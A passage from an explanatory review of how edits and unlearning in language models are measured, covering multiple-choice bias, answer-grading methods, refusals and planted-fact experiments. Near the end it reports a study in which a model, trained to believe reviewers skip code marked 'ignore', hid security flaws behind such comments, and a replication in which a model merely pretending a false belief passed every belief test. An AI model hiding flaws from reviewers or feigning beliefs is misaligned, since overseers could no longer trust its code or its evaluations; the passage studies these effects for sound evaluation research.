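| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but the direct-answer results are uneven, with the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model showing a larger gap than the 32-billion-parameter one. Reasoning had a more consistent effect, although GPT-5.2 had its largest gap when it reasoned with examples. With reasoning but no examples, GPT-5.2's gap was larger in Chinese (20.8 points) than in English (3.6), and Qwen3-32B's was larger in Arabic (29.5) than in English (2.9).

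Editing and unlearning experiments often use small models and read the answer directly from the letter probabilities. Position bias tends to be worst under these conditions. Letting the model reason first would reduce the bias but might change what the test measures, since the model could reason its way to an answer it would not give directly.

A tester can check a particular model for bias with fairly little effort. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes a procedure that shuffles the options once and uses McNemar's exact test to compare the results before and after the shuffle, based only on the questions whose outcome changed. The procedure also tests whether the model picks each letter about equally often.

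### Weak binding between letters and answers

To choose from a lettered list, a model must also match its answer to a letter, which researchers call symbol binding. If the binding is weak, a general preference for A can lead the model to pick Vienna, option A, even though it has retained the edited answer, Rantzau.

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, measure binding by asking each question with its options in every possible order and recording the share of runs that give the most common answer text. On the Wattenbach item, a model that always picks the first option would score two out of six, or 33%. A model that always picks Berlin would score 100% whether or not Berlin is correct, because the score measures only consistency.

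They also found that fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions did not remove selection bias. After such training, Llama 2 7B scored 65.7% on MMLU when every correct answer was at A and 45.6% when every one was at B. The 13-billion-parameter version scored higher with the answers at B (64.6%) than at A (54.8%). The bias also seemed to depend on the training data.

Xue and colleagues tried to strengthen the binding by training the models on answer texts as well as letters and penalising them for pairing letters with the wrong texts. After this training, moving the correct answers changed accuracy by an average of 2.7 points in the smaller model, down from 7.7, and 3.0 points in the larger, down from 3.8. Agreement across orders rose by only 1.9 and 0.5 points, so weak binding, at least as they measure it, may not be the whole cause of the bias.

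Many edits are a form of fine-tuning, so they might also change a model's letter preferences. A tester who compared answers in one fixed option order before and after the edit could mistake that change for a change in the model's knowledge of the fact. Rotating the options for both the original and edited models guards against this. A tester using PriDe should estimate the letter preferences separately for each model.

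Weak binding can hide a lot of retained knowledge. Suppose a model retains 80 of 100 facts but picks the right letter for only 60 of them and a wrong letter for the other 20. It guesses on the 20 facts it does not retain and gets about 7 right, for a score of about 67%. The usual correction for guessing gives an estimate of 50% retained, but the true figure is 80%. If the facts are new answers after an edit, the edit looks weaker than it is. If they are old answers after unlearning, the model seems to have forgotten facts it still retains.

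Scoring the answer texts instead of the letters avoids the binding step, but answer length becomes a problem again. Alzahrani and colleagues found that letter scoring gave the highest accuracy but also the most bias, while scoring each answer without showing the list almost eliminated the bias and tended to lower accuracy. As a compromise, they recommend showing the model the whole list and scoring the answer texts.

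Another check is to ask multiple-choice questions about unrelated facts. A drop in accuracy on these questions after the edit suggests that the edit has damaged the model's ability to handle the format. This check would miss damage confined to the topic that the developer tried to remove.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. To test whether low scores on biology questions came from ignorance or from too little practice with multiple choice, they gave one of these models, and one trained on unfiltered text, further training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the biology questions, which left the gap between them almost unchanged, so lack of practice explained little of it.

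### Answers that a model can guess from the options

Even with perfect rotation and perfect binding, the options themselves would contain clues to the answer. Item writers often take more care over the correct answer, which makes it longer or more specific than the distractors. O'Brien and colleagues used biology questions from WMDP, a public benchmark of knowledge related to dangerous weapons that is popular in unlearning research. Always picking the longest of the four options in these questions scores 46%, against 25% for chance.

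O'Brien and colleagues then gave three other models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B picked the correct answer 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.8%. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20.

They set these 405 aside as open to shortcuts and kept the other 868 as a "robust" set. They also made a fill-in version that lists no options and uses length-corrected text scoring. It has 1,076 questions because the other 197 make no sense without the options. The table gives the accuracy of their own models, two of which they trained on filtered data.

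| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | Fill-in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |

The strongly filtered model got 49% of the shortcut questions right, although it had seen little of the relevant material. If a developer unlearned the same topic from an ordinary model and it got the same score, the result could look like a partial failure, even though it would match a model that had hardly learned the topic. The filtered model scores at chance on the fill-in version but still ten points above chance on the robust multiple-choice set. Shortcuts may not explain that whole difference, since the fill-in version is harder for the unfiltered model too.

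The shortcut questions also evidently test a good deal of real knowledge. The weak filter lowered accuracy on them by about 17 points and the strong filter by 24, while each lowered accuracy on the robust questions by only about 9. A model that has learned some virology may recognise the only true statement in a list without the question. This counts as a shortcut in an options-only test, so removing every such item discards useful evidence.

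Further results suggest that models can get better at multiple choice without learning the facts. When O'Brien and colleagues manipulated the filtered models' internal activity to draw out correct answers, accuracy rose on multiple-choice questions but not on the fill-in version. Training on deliberately false biology documents also often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had got better at using clues in the test.

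Clues in an answer option make the model more likely to choose it. In unlearning, the option with clues is usually the old answer, because it is true and the benchmark's authors wrote it as the correct answer, so the model seems to retain more than it does. In editing, clues could make the edit look stronger if the new answer has more detail than its distractors, or weaker if a carefully worded old answer appears beside a crude new one.

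Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, recommend producing all the options in the same way. They cite HellaSwag, a commonsense test in which people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the distractors. HellaSwag has the highest known accuracy for models that see only the options. A test of edited facts would have a similar flaw if its correct answers came from a database and its distractors from a language model.

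They also recommend contrast sets, which are pairs of questions with identical options but different correct answers. For the Wattenbach item, the partner question could ask about a historian born in Berlin and list the same three towns. A model that picks Rantzau both times is responding to the options, or to something else the questions share. Such pairs take work to write, and some facts may have no suitable partner.

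The options-only test is easier to run, and it is more informative when given to both the edited and the unedited model. Suppose the unedited model picks the new answer 30% of the time, with or without the question. After the edit, it picks that answer 70% of the time with the question and 45% without. The edit made the model more likely to pick the new answer regardless of the question, which accounts for 15 points of the 40-point rise. Roughly 25 points depend on the question. This subtraction assumes that the two effects add up, which they may not.

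A model that never learned the fact is a better baseline for unlearning than an unedited model, which still has the fact. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues come close to such a model.

### Whether to replace multiple choice

Balepur and colleagues made a broader case against the format at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They argue that picking the best option tests whether a model can validate an answer, and that models that validate answers well do not always generate good ones. Students, too, can solve multiple-choice questions about material they don't fully understand.

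The multiple-choice format is also quite unlike ordinary use. By one estimate, at most 7.2% of the requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations ask the model to evaluate or compare things, while 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 are multiple choice.

Balepur and colleagues propose two replacements for the standard multiple-choice format. In the first, called constructed response, the model sees no options and gives a short answer, which the tester compares with the key. The second keeps the options but has the model justify its choice. In their example, a model picks "fuel" when asked what heat, light and sound are forms of, then explains correctly that they are forms of energy. Scoring only the letter would miss that knowledge. For an edited fact, an explanation could similarly show that a model picked the new answer but still gave the old one in its reasoning. However, Balepur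 and colleagues warn that models' explanations often don't reflect how the models reached their answers.

Balepur and colleagues also give reasons to keep multiple choice. Scoring is cheap, objective and easy to reproduce, while human or machine grading of free replies is subjective, hard to extend to every subject and easy to game. They therefore want to reform the format and use it less, but not abandon it. O'Brien and colleagues also defend it on practical grounds, because their models had no chatbot training and multiple choice offered a standard way to test them.

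For edited facts, the argument about ordinary use depends on the purpose of the edit. A developer who has updated the name of a prime minister mostly needs to know what the model will write when someone asks, and people seldom supply a list of possible answers. With unlearning, however, someone who has a few possible answers to a dangerous question could use the model to choose between them. A fact that the model can only recognise may therefore still leak, and an open-ended test alone could miss it.

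Testers cannot always make a multiple-choice test open-ended by deleting its options. O'Brien and colleagues left 197 WMDP questions, 15% of the total, out of their fill-in version, and many of these ask which of several statements is best or worst. Where conversion is possible, it removes letter bias, weak binding and clues in the distractors, but someone then has to judge the free-form answers.

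## How open-ended answers are collected and graded

A tester who removes the answer options must decide how to get an answer out of the model and how to grade it. Researchers use "open-ended" for several procedures, and the same edited model can pass one and fail another.

### Five ways to score one answer

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests edits with questions such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?", where the new answer is "Horacio Coppola". Suppose an edited model would reply "Walter Gropius" on its own, and that each word is one token.

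Teacher forcing, which text scoring uses to compare options, can also score a single answer. The tester checks whether the model's most probable first word is "Horacio". It is "Walter", so the first word is wrong. The tester then adds "Horacio" to the prompt and checks the next word, which may well be "Coppola". If so, the second word counts as correct and the score is 50%, although the model would have written neither word.

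Under free decoding, the model continues from its own "Walter" and writes "Gropius". The tester then has at least four ways to grade the reply:

- Exact match requires the reply to be the target answer and nothing else.
- String search looks for the target anywhere in the reply.
- ROUGE-L, a measure that researchers devised for grading automatic summaries, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, ignoring gaps. Dividing its length by the number of words in the reply gives the precision P, and dividing by the number in the target gives the recall R. The score is usually 2PR/(P + R).
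- A model judge reads the question, the target and the reply, and returns a verdict.

The table applies these to five possible replies. The last column gives the verdict that a careful judge should reach.

| Reply | Exact match | String search | ROUGE-L | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horacio Coppola | Right | Right | 1.00 | Right |
| Coppola | Wrong | Wrong | 0.67 | Right |
| She married the photographer Horacio Coppola | Wrong | Right | 0.50 | Right |
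| Walter Gropius | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | Wrong |
| Walter Gropius. She later worked with Horacio Coppola | Wrong | Right | 0.40 | Wrong |

### Partial credit under teacher forcing

Most editing tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Teacher forcing and free decoding from the same prompt can then differ only after the model's first mistake, because until that point the model is reading the same text. If every token is correct under teacher forcing, the model would also write the whole answer correctly unaided. Teacher forcing therefore inflates scores by crediting correct tokens that follow a mistake.

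That credit can be large. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* Once the tester has supplied "Massachusetts", a model is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. A model that got only the first word wrong would score three out of four.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect on an unedited Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, using 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a common editing dataset. A model judge found that the model's own replies agreed with the dataset's answers on only 33% of the questions. Under teacher forcing, the model got 40.6% of the words right on those questions and 37.6% on the rest, a difference of only three points between facts it had and facts it lacked. These questions check that an edit leaves other facts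 alone, but a model can get the same credit for new answers. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) reports that an unedited Llama 3.1 model scored 33.1% on the new answers in ZsRE, so a score of 40% after an edit would mean very little.

### Yang and colleagues' test of six editing methods

Yang and colleagues built a dataset called QAEdit to test whether editing methods with near-perfect scores in earlier papers would also do well in ordinary question answering. It has 19,249 questions from three existing collections: Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA (from trivia websites) and SimpleQA (short factual questions from OpenAI). GPT-4 identified the subject of each question and wrote a paraphrase. The researchers tested each model only on questions it had answered wrongly before editing, so the edits correct real errors.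 This left 10,213 to 12,715 questions per model.

The researchers tested six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. FT-M fine-tunes the model on the new answer. MEND uses a second network to predict weight changes, but it did not work with Llama-3-8b. ROME and MEMIT rewrite layers that seem to store the fact, while GRACE and WISE keep the edits in a separate memory. The researchers made each edit separately on a fresh copy of the model.

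Every edit is scored in two ways. The conventional test gives the model the bare question, uses teacher forcing and measures the share of correct words. The "real-world" test adds a short instruction to answer the question and lets the model write until it reaches a natural stopping point, such as a full stop or a new line. GPT-4o-mini then judges whether the reply is right or wrong.

On Llama-2-7b-chat, the six methods succeeded on an average of 38.5% of QAEdit questions in the real-world test, compared with about 96% in the conventional one. FT-M reached 61.1%, ROME 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2%, MEND 33.3%, WISE 21.6% and GRACE 1.2%. The new questions were not the main reason for the low scores, since switching to the real-world test also lowered the average across all three models from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, an older set of deliberately false edits.

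Yang and colleagues ran controlled comparisons with Llama-3-8b on 3,000 QAEdit questions to separate the causes. The table below shows their results, with one thing changed from each row to the next.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, teacher forcing, share of correct words | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% | 97.1% |
| Add an instruction | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% | 80.5% |
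| Switch to free decoding, cut at the target's length | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% | 61.3% |
| Switch to a model judge | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Let the reply run to a natural stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 34.4% |

Teacher forcing accounts for about 19 points of the fall here, but the amount depends on the prompt. With the bare question, switching to free decoding lowered scores by only 4 points on average, and FT-M's score did not fall at all. The editing methods had trained on exactly that wording, so the models rarely made a first mistake that teacher forcing would have hidden. GRACE is the clearest example, scoring 99.6% under free decoding with the bare question and 3.6% with an instruction in front of it.

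The stopping rule mattered at least as much as teacher forcing. Letting the reply run on lowered scores by 20 points with the instruction and 61 without it. Some replies added something false. For example, one model gave the correct date for April Fools' Day, "April 1st", then said that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Other replies repeated the answer, such as one that named the first winner of the physics Nobel Prize, Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, over and over. Under its instructions, the judge marks a repeated answer as incorrect. That is reasonable for a product that people will use, but it is misleading as evidence about retention, because a model that keeps writing "Röntgen" has clearly retained the new answer.

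Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in a row to the same model. Average success in the real-world test fell to about 9%, though FT-M scored 40.5%. Even the conventional test averaged only about 42%, so lenient scoring hid only part of the damage.

### Other gaps between the two procedures

Jung and colleagues report more recent scores for both procedures after long series of edits, and some of the differences are large. On Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit, a method designed to protect existing knowledge, scored 98.6% under teacher forcing and 20.1% under free decoding. Teacher forcing cannot explain most of that difference. If no answer is longer than five tokens, each answer containing a mistake loses at least a fifth of its credit, so an average of 98.6% means that at most 7% of answers contain a mistake. Greedy decoding from the same prompt would have produced the other 93% correctly.

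The prompt is the more likely cause. Jung and colleagues made the edits with unfinished sentences, such as "jazz was created in the country of", but tested free decoding with a question-and-answer layout in chat format. They searched the first 16 tokens of the reply for the new answer. On paraphrased questions, which suit that layout better, AlphaEdit scored slightly higher under free decoding (38.9%) than under teacher forcing (36.9%).

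Free decoding with string search can also be the more lenient test, because the answer may appear anywhere in the reply. Pohl and colleagues used MEMIT to edit GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters. The edited model scored 31.2% on CounterFact under teacher forcing and 46.2% when they searched its 20-token replies for the answer.

A low score under free decoding does not prove that an edit had no effect, either. In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 successive edits to a Llama 3 model with FT-M, and the edited model gave the new answer to only 16.6% of ZsRE questions. Further training that rewarded correct answers in the model's own replies raised its score to 62.9%, but raised an unedited model's score only from 2.8% to 5.2%. FT-M had apparently made many new answers easier to reach through training, even where the model did not yet give them.

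### When string matching goes wrong

String search sometimes matches the expected word in the wrong part of a model's output. Pohl and colleagues asked an edited model to continue "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", with "Rome" as the expected answer. The model wrote about the Italian Parliament and later added that De Gasperi was born in Rome, which the search counted as correct. When asked about the main mineral in lithium batteries, the model correctly began with "Lithium", but the search missed it because of the capital letter and matched a lower-case "lithium" later on. Since the question contains the expected word, a model could also have passed by repeating it.

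Longer replies offer more chances for an accidental match. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 test items by hand and found that false matches started to increase once replies exceeded about 30 tokens. Missed answers were fairly rare when replies had at least ten tokens. They deliberately took 150 of the items from cases where a match first appeared late in the reply, so the sample's raw error rates would overstate the problem in an ordinary test.

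Exact match has the opposite weakness. It rejects "MIT" when the target is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", and Gu and colleagues note that formatting differences can also cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Liu and colleagues found that only 0.5% of the ZsRE replies their judge considered consistent with the target matched it exactly, compared with 35.7% on a version of CounterFact. Exact match on ZsRE therefore measured almost entirely the style of the replies.

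ROUGE-L counts shared words whether or not they carry the answer, which is a particular problem when the target is a full sentence. If the target is "Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola", the wrong reply "Grete Stern was married to Walter Gropius" shares five of its seven words and scores 0.71. The correct reply "Horacio Coppola" scores only 0.44 because it omits the five words that restate the question. If Coppola were the old answer in an unlearning test, a model that had forgotten the name but wrote in full sentences would appear to have retained most of the answer.

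### Model judges

A model judge can recognise synonyms and ignore harmless extra words, but its verdicts depend on its instructions. Pohl and colleagues told their judges to assess the first answer in the reply, while Yang and colleagues had theirs consider the whole reply. The judge in *EtCon* takes the last answer marked as final in the reply, and rejects replies that offer several answers or contradict themselves.

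These rules can produce opposite verdicts on the same reply. Li and colleagues print two replies from a test in which an edit was meant to change the football manager Fernando Santos's citizenship from Portugal to the United States. One gives "United States of America, Portugal" as its final answer. The other gives the United States, then immediately corrects it to Portugal. String search would pass both replies, and so would a judge that looked only at the first final answer. The *EtCon* judge fails both. Neither a pass nor a fail records the most useful evidence, that the model can still produce the old answer as well as the new one.

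Li and colleagues ask their models to work step by step, and in both replies the model reached Portugal in its reasoning but gave the United States as its final answer. The researchers had trained these models without part of the reward, which encouraged this kind of hedging. A tester who wants to detect the old answer should therefore read the reasoning too.

Some judges give partial marks. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5 for answers that require two linked facts. A reply scores 3 if it gets the first fact right and then goes off topic, but 0 if it states the edited fact and then reverts to the original fact. The judge's instructions are to choose the lower score when in doubt, so uncertain cases count against the edit.

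Longer answers give a model more chances to lose marks. Gu and colleagues point out that most editing targets have fewer than five tokens, while tests with model judges often allow replies of up to 512 tokens. A judge that reads the whole reply is grading the model's fluency and whether it stops after answering, as well as whether it gets the fact right.

Pohl and colleagues give the clearest figures on how well automatic grading agrees with people. They compared two judge models and string search with their own human ratings, using 24-token replies from edited versions of GPT-J. Many of the new answers were false, so they told the judges to treat the new answer as true; otherwise a judge might have marked it wrong from its own knowledge. Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the human ratings on 90% to 96% of replies, depending on the dataset, slightly better than string search at 88% to 92%. The smaller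 Mistral-7B did much worse, at 63% to 76%. Yang and colleagues say that a human check also favoured their judge over exact match, but they give no agreement rate.

### Grading whole articles

Human graders do not always agree, especially about longer texts. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to grade edits across whole passages. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for instance, they would ask the model for an article about the tower and another about the Champ de Mars, the Paris park where it actually stands. Graduate students rated the passages on seven-point scales for consistency with the edit, consistency with other facts, fluency and similar qualities.

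The students' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.3, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A new group of raters reached only 0.35, though they agreed more (0.55) on whether a passage reflected the edit. Four of the researchers reached about 0.65 on the narrower task of deciding whether a passage supported, contradicted or did not address a specific claim. A judge can hardly be more reliable than the human ratings used to check it, so narrow questions about one fact are a better basis for measuring retention than general ratings of quality.

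The articles contained problems that short answers would miss. One article said that Nintendo created the iPod, then credited Apple in the next sentence. After an edit meant to make Russia the birthplace of the French writer Paul Guimard, the model instead described a Russian cosplayer of the same name, born in the 1980s, and its related article still described the original Guimard. Conventional scores correlated only weakly (0.10 to 0.17) with the ratings of how well the articles reflected the edit.

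### What a refusal means

A reply such as "I can't confirm that" contains neither the old answer nor the new one, and a tester cannot tell from the text alone whether the model has no answer or has one and doesn't state it. Rosati and colleagues saw the second case when GPT-4 rejected a new fact they had put in its prompt, since the model could not have lacked an answer that the prompt supplied.

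Most graders count refusals as failures to give the target answer. This makes an edit look weaker if the model has learned the new answer but refuses to give it, and makes unlearning look more thorough if the model still has the old answer but refuses to give it. Some unlearning methods are designed to produce refusals. If a model gives the new answer to 40 of 100 questions, the old answer to 20 and some other answer to 10, and refuses the remaining 30, the old answer survives for at least 20 facts and possibly as many as 50.

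Further questions can narrow that range. If the model also refuses similar questions about unedited facts that it could answer before, the edit has probably made it more cautious in general. If it refuses only the edited questions, a multiple-choice question with no option to decline may show whether it still prefers the old answer.

### Which errors favour the edit

An edit looks better than it is when the test gives partial credit under teacher forcing, repeats the wording of the edit in the prompt, or cuts off replies at the target's length. Accidental string matches also inflate the score, as does ROUGE-L when it credits words that only restate the question. An edit looks worse than it is when exact match rejects a synonym or a full sentence, when a judge penalises repetition, or when a grader counts every refusal as a failure. These effects are reversed in tests of whether an old answer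 survives unlearning.

The conventional tests of editing combined several of the errors that inflate scores, while the final test by Yang and colleagues added a strict judge and replies of unrestricted length. The second-to-last row of their results may best show whether Llama-3-8b had retained the new answers. In that test, a judge graded only the opening words of freely written replies, and the average score was 54.5%, with ROME at 78.3%. Even these figures are a little high, since a model that opened with the new answer could have gone on to retract it.

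## Experiments that plant a fact and ask about it in both formats

Even perfect grading can't show where an answer came from. A model may name the right country because of an edit, because the fact appeared thousands of times in its training data, or because the country is a good guess. Developers seldom publish their training data, and published collections are so large that it is hard to estimate how often a given fact appears. If a model recognises one real fact but can't recall another, the cause may be the form of the question, or the first fact may have appeared more often in training.

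Researchers can avoid this problem by planting facts. They write sentences about something that cannot have appeared in the model's earlier training data, train the model on them and then ask about it. They know how often the fact appeared in training, in what words and at what stage, and they can measure how well the model guesses by asking the same questions before this training.

### Recognition before recall

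Davidson and colleagues invented 25 facts in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One of the 150 facts is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten paraphrases of each fact and trained eight models on these sentences, using a small model (three to four billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2). The training text contained only statements, with no multiple-choice or open-ended questions.

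The researchers tested recall with an open-ended question, such as what cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They tested recognition by giving the model the same question with one proposed answer and asking whether that answer was right. Unlike a forced-choice probe, this yes-or-no verification doesn't require the model to compare candidates. To offset any tendency to agree, the researchers asked in one version whether the answer was correct and in another whether it was incorrect. They gave equal weight to accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so the chance level was 50%.

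The experiment had three phases. In the first, the models learned the facts, and all eight developed recognition before recall. For a time, each model could verify facts well above chance but produce almost none of them. This gap usually closed with more training, though the smallest Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The gap was not visible in the training loss, which measures how well a model predicts the training sentences and fell steadily throughout this period.

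In the second phase, the researchers continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Recall of the planted facts collapsed. Recognition declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy, especially in the larger models and those that had trained longer on the planted facts. A tester who used only open-ended questions would have concluded that the later training had erased the facts, even though the models could still answer yes-or-no questions about many of them correctly.

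Some of this difference comes from guessing, because a model that has lost everything still scores about 50% on the yes-or-no questions but about 0% on the open-ended ones. After the usual correction for guessing, a drop from 100% to 75% in recognition is the same loss as a drop from 100% to 50% in recall. This correction would narrow the reported gap, but guessing can't explain a stage at which recognition is well above chance and recall is near zero.

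The wrong candidates also affect how hard the test is, just as distractors do in a list. One of the control questions proposes Hoibalbali as the cure for malaria, and a model could reject that because of what it has learned about malaria. A harder test would propose another invented drug that the model had learned as the cure for a different invented disease. A model with only a vague association between the names would be more likely to fail it.

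### Models that confirm both answers

In the third phase, the researchers rewrote the training sentences so that each gave a new answer, and trained the models on these alone. When asked open-ended questions, the models gave the new answer and almost entirely stopped giving the old one. In the yes-or-no test, however, they accepted the new answer but still accepted the old one.

Davidson and colleagues don't find this surprising, because nothing in the new sentences stated that the old answer was wrong. Real updates often leave this out too. An article about a new prime minister might not mention that the previous one has left office, so a model trained on it could learn the new name without learning to reject the old one.

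The experiment did not include a forced choice between the two answers, and its results don't fully determine which one the model would choose. In a yes-or-no test, the model accepts any answer whose support passes some threshold, so it can accept both answers even if its support for one is far stronger.

Suppose a model has learned new answers to 100 questions. In yes-or-no tests, it accepts both the old and new answers for 60 questions, only the new one for 25, only the old one for 5, and neither for 10. It then has to choose between the two answers, and it splits evenly on the 10 questions for which it accepts neither. How often it chooses the new answer overall depends mostly on the 60 questions for which it accepts both.

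| When the model accepts both answers | Picks of the new answer | Picks of the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| The new answer is always stronger | 90 | 10 |
| The two are equally strong | 60 | 40 |
| The old answer is always stronger | 30 | 70 |

The models in the experiment wrote the new answer when given no options, so the case in the first row is the most likely. A forced choice would then make the update look almost complete and miss the old answers that the model still accepts. If the two answers were equally strong, the model's preference for a position or letter could determine which one it picks. With the option order rotated and a third, unused answer added, the new and old answers would each get about half the picks. The usual correction for guessing would then put retention of each at only 25%, although the model accepts both every time.

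The same study also reports how OpenAI's GPT 5.4 answered questions about the scores of basketball games played around 2013. The model answered 50% of the open-ended questions correctly. When asked to judge a given score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a slightly altered one 88% of the time. If these two judgments are independent, it would accept only the right score for 70% of games, only the wrong one for about 2%, both for 10% and neither for 18%. If it chose at random when it accepted both or neither, it would pick the right score 84% of the time in a forced choice between the two, and so look far more knowledgeable than it does in the open-ended test.

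A model may also accept both answers because it tends to agree with whatever it reads. GPT 5.4 mini, at medium reasoning, accepted 91% of true statements about share prices, game scores and lottery numbers, but also 57% of false ones. A tester can check for this tendency by proposing a third answer that the model never trained on. In the experiment with invented facts, accuracy on the control questions barely changed during the update, so a general habit of agreeing is an unlikely explanation.

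Davidson and colleagues also looked for leftover answers in commercial models, using the weekly Billboard chart of popular songs. The models were less likely to reject a song that held the same rank in a nearby week than a random song from the top ten, and the effect was largest one week away. They interpret this as a trace of the state in which both answers survive, but it could also be ordinary confusion about dates. For Gemini 3 Flash, the effect was about as strong for later weeks as for earlier ones, and a later song can't be an outdated answer. GPT 5.4 made the mistake more often with songs from earlier weeks, which fits their interpretation better.

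### Four measures of a planted claim

Nothing the models had learned before competed with Hoibalbali. Most edits have to replace an answer the model already has, sometimes one that appears throughout the training data. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) planted false claims that competed with true ones. They had a language model write documents that treated a false claim as true, then trained other models on those documents as if they were ordinary text. In the main experiments, they trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents.

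They define a belief loosely, as behaving consistently with a fact in a wide range of contexts, and leave open whether language models have beliefs in any deeper sense. They measure belief in four ways, and in each a high score means the model favours the planted answer.

| Measure | What the model receives | Is the old answer shown? |
|---|---|---|
| MCQ Knowledge | A question with four options | Not necessarily |
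| MCQ Distinguish | A multiple-choice question with the true and the planted answer among the options | Yes |
| Open-Ended Belief | A question without options, with a model judge grading the reply | No |
| Generative Distinguish | Descriptions of the true and the false version, with a request to reason about which is more likely | Yes |

The first two measures are forced-choice probes, and the other two require a written reply. But Generative Distinguish also supplies both candidate answers, so it is in effect a choice between two options with room to reason. The measures therefore differ in the form of the reply and in whether the prompt includes the old answer, and the second difference mattered a great deal.

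The planted claims fell into three classes. Some concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. One replaced the 500-billion-dollar Stargate project for AI infrastructure with a 5-billion-dollar project called Gateway. Others contradicted events before the cutoff, such as a claim that Saudi Arabia was one of twelve bidders for the 2034 World Cup, when it was the only one. Claims in the third class were "egregiously false", such as that cakes should bake at 450°F or that gravity follows an inverse-cube law.

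Training raised scores on both multiple-choice measures and led the models to give the planted answer to open-ended questions. Scores on Generative Distinguish were lower and fell steadily from the first class to the third. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method can plant all but the most implausible claims.

The relevant result on both multiple-choice tests is the rise from the baseline. Untrained models scored above the 25% chance level on MCQ Knowledge because the wording or context sometimes gave away the planted answer, a form of the shortcuts described earlier. Some baselines on MCQ Distinguish were also high for events after the cutoff. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, so the false version, in which nothing remarkable happened, often seemed more likely.

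Wang and colleagues left refusals out of the open-ended scores, which makes the scores higher than if they had counted refusals as misses. When asked about recent events, untrained models refused to answer about 50% of the time and trained ones about 20%, often because the event seemed to fall after their knowledge cutoff.

The model that learned the false law of gravity used the inverse-cube law to solve a physics problem. But when it read descriptions of both laws and had to reason about which was true, it identified the inverse-square law. The edit therefore looked successful on the open-ended question but not on the choice between two versions. This reverses the usual pattern, in which recognition makes a new answer look better retained. Unlike the physics problem, the comparison brought out the old answer, which had a great deal of support from the original training.

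Another experiment shows that a model can act on a claim that it rejects when asked. Wang and colleagues planted the claim that human reviewers always skip code marked with an "ignore" comment, then instructed the model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote. The model sometimes added such comments, but its score on Generative Distinguish was close to zero, meaning that it almost always picked out the planted claim as the false version. Putting the claim in the model's instructions instead of training the model on it had a similar effect on its code.

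### A model that only pretends

That last result points to a weakness in all four measures. A model can give answers that fit a claim simply because of an instruction in its prompt. A replication tested this with Llama 3.3 70B and the false claim that honey spoils quickly. The replicator left the model's weights unchanged and used a system prompt (standing instructions the model reads before the conversation) to tell it to pretend the claim was true. The model scored 100% on all four measures.

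This model still had the old answer and had not learned a new one. A model that only answers as if it had learned a planted fact passes both the multiple-choice and the open-ended questions, so neither format, nor agreement between them, can show that the fact was learned.

It is reasonable to assume that an unaltered model, asked a plain question with no instruction to pretend, usually gives the answer it would use elsewhere. This assumption is less convincing for a model that has just trained on thousands of false documents, because the training might have taught it to pretend. To rule this out, a tester needs questions that a pretending model would answer differently from one that believes the planted fact.

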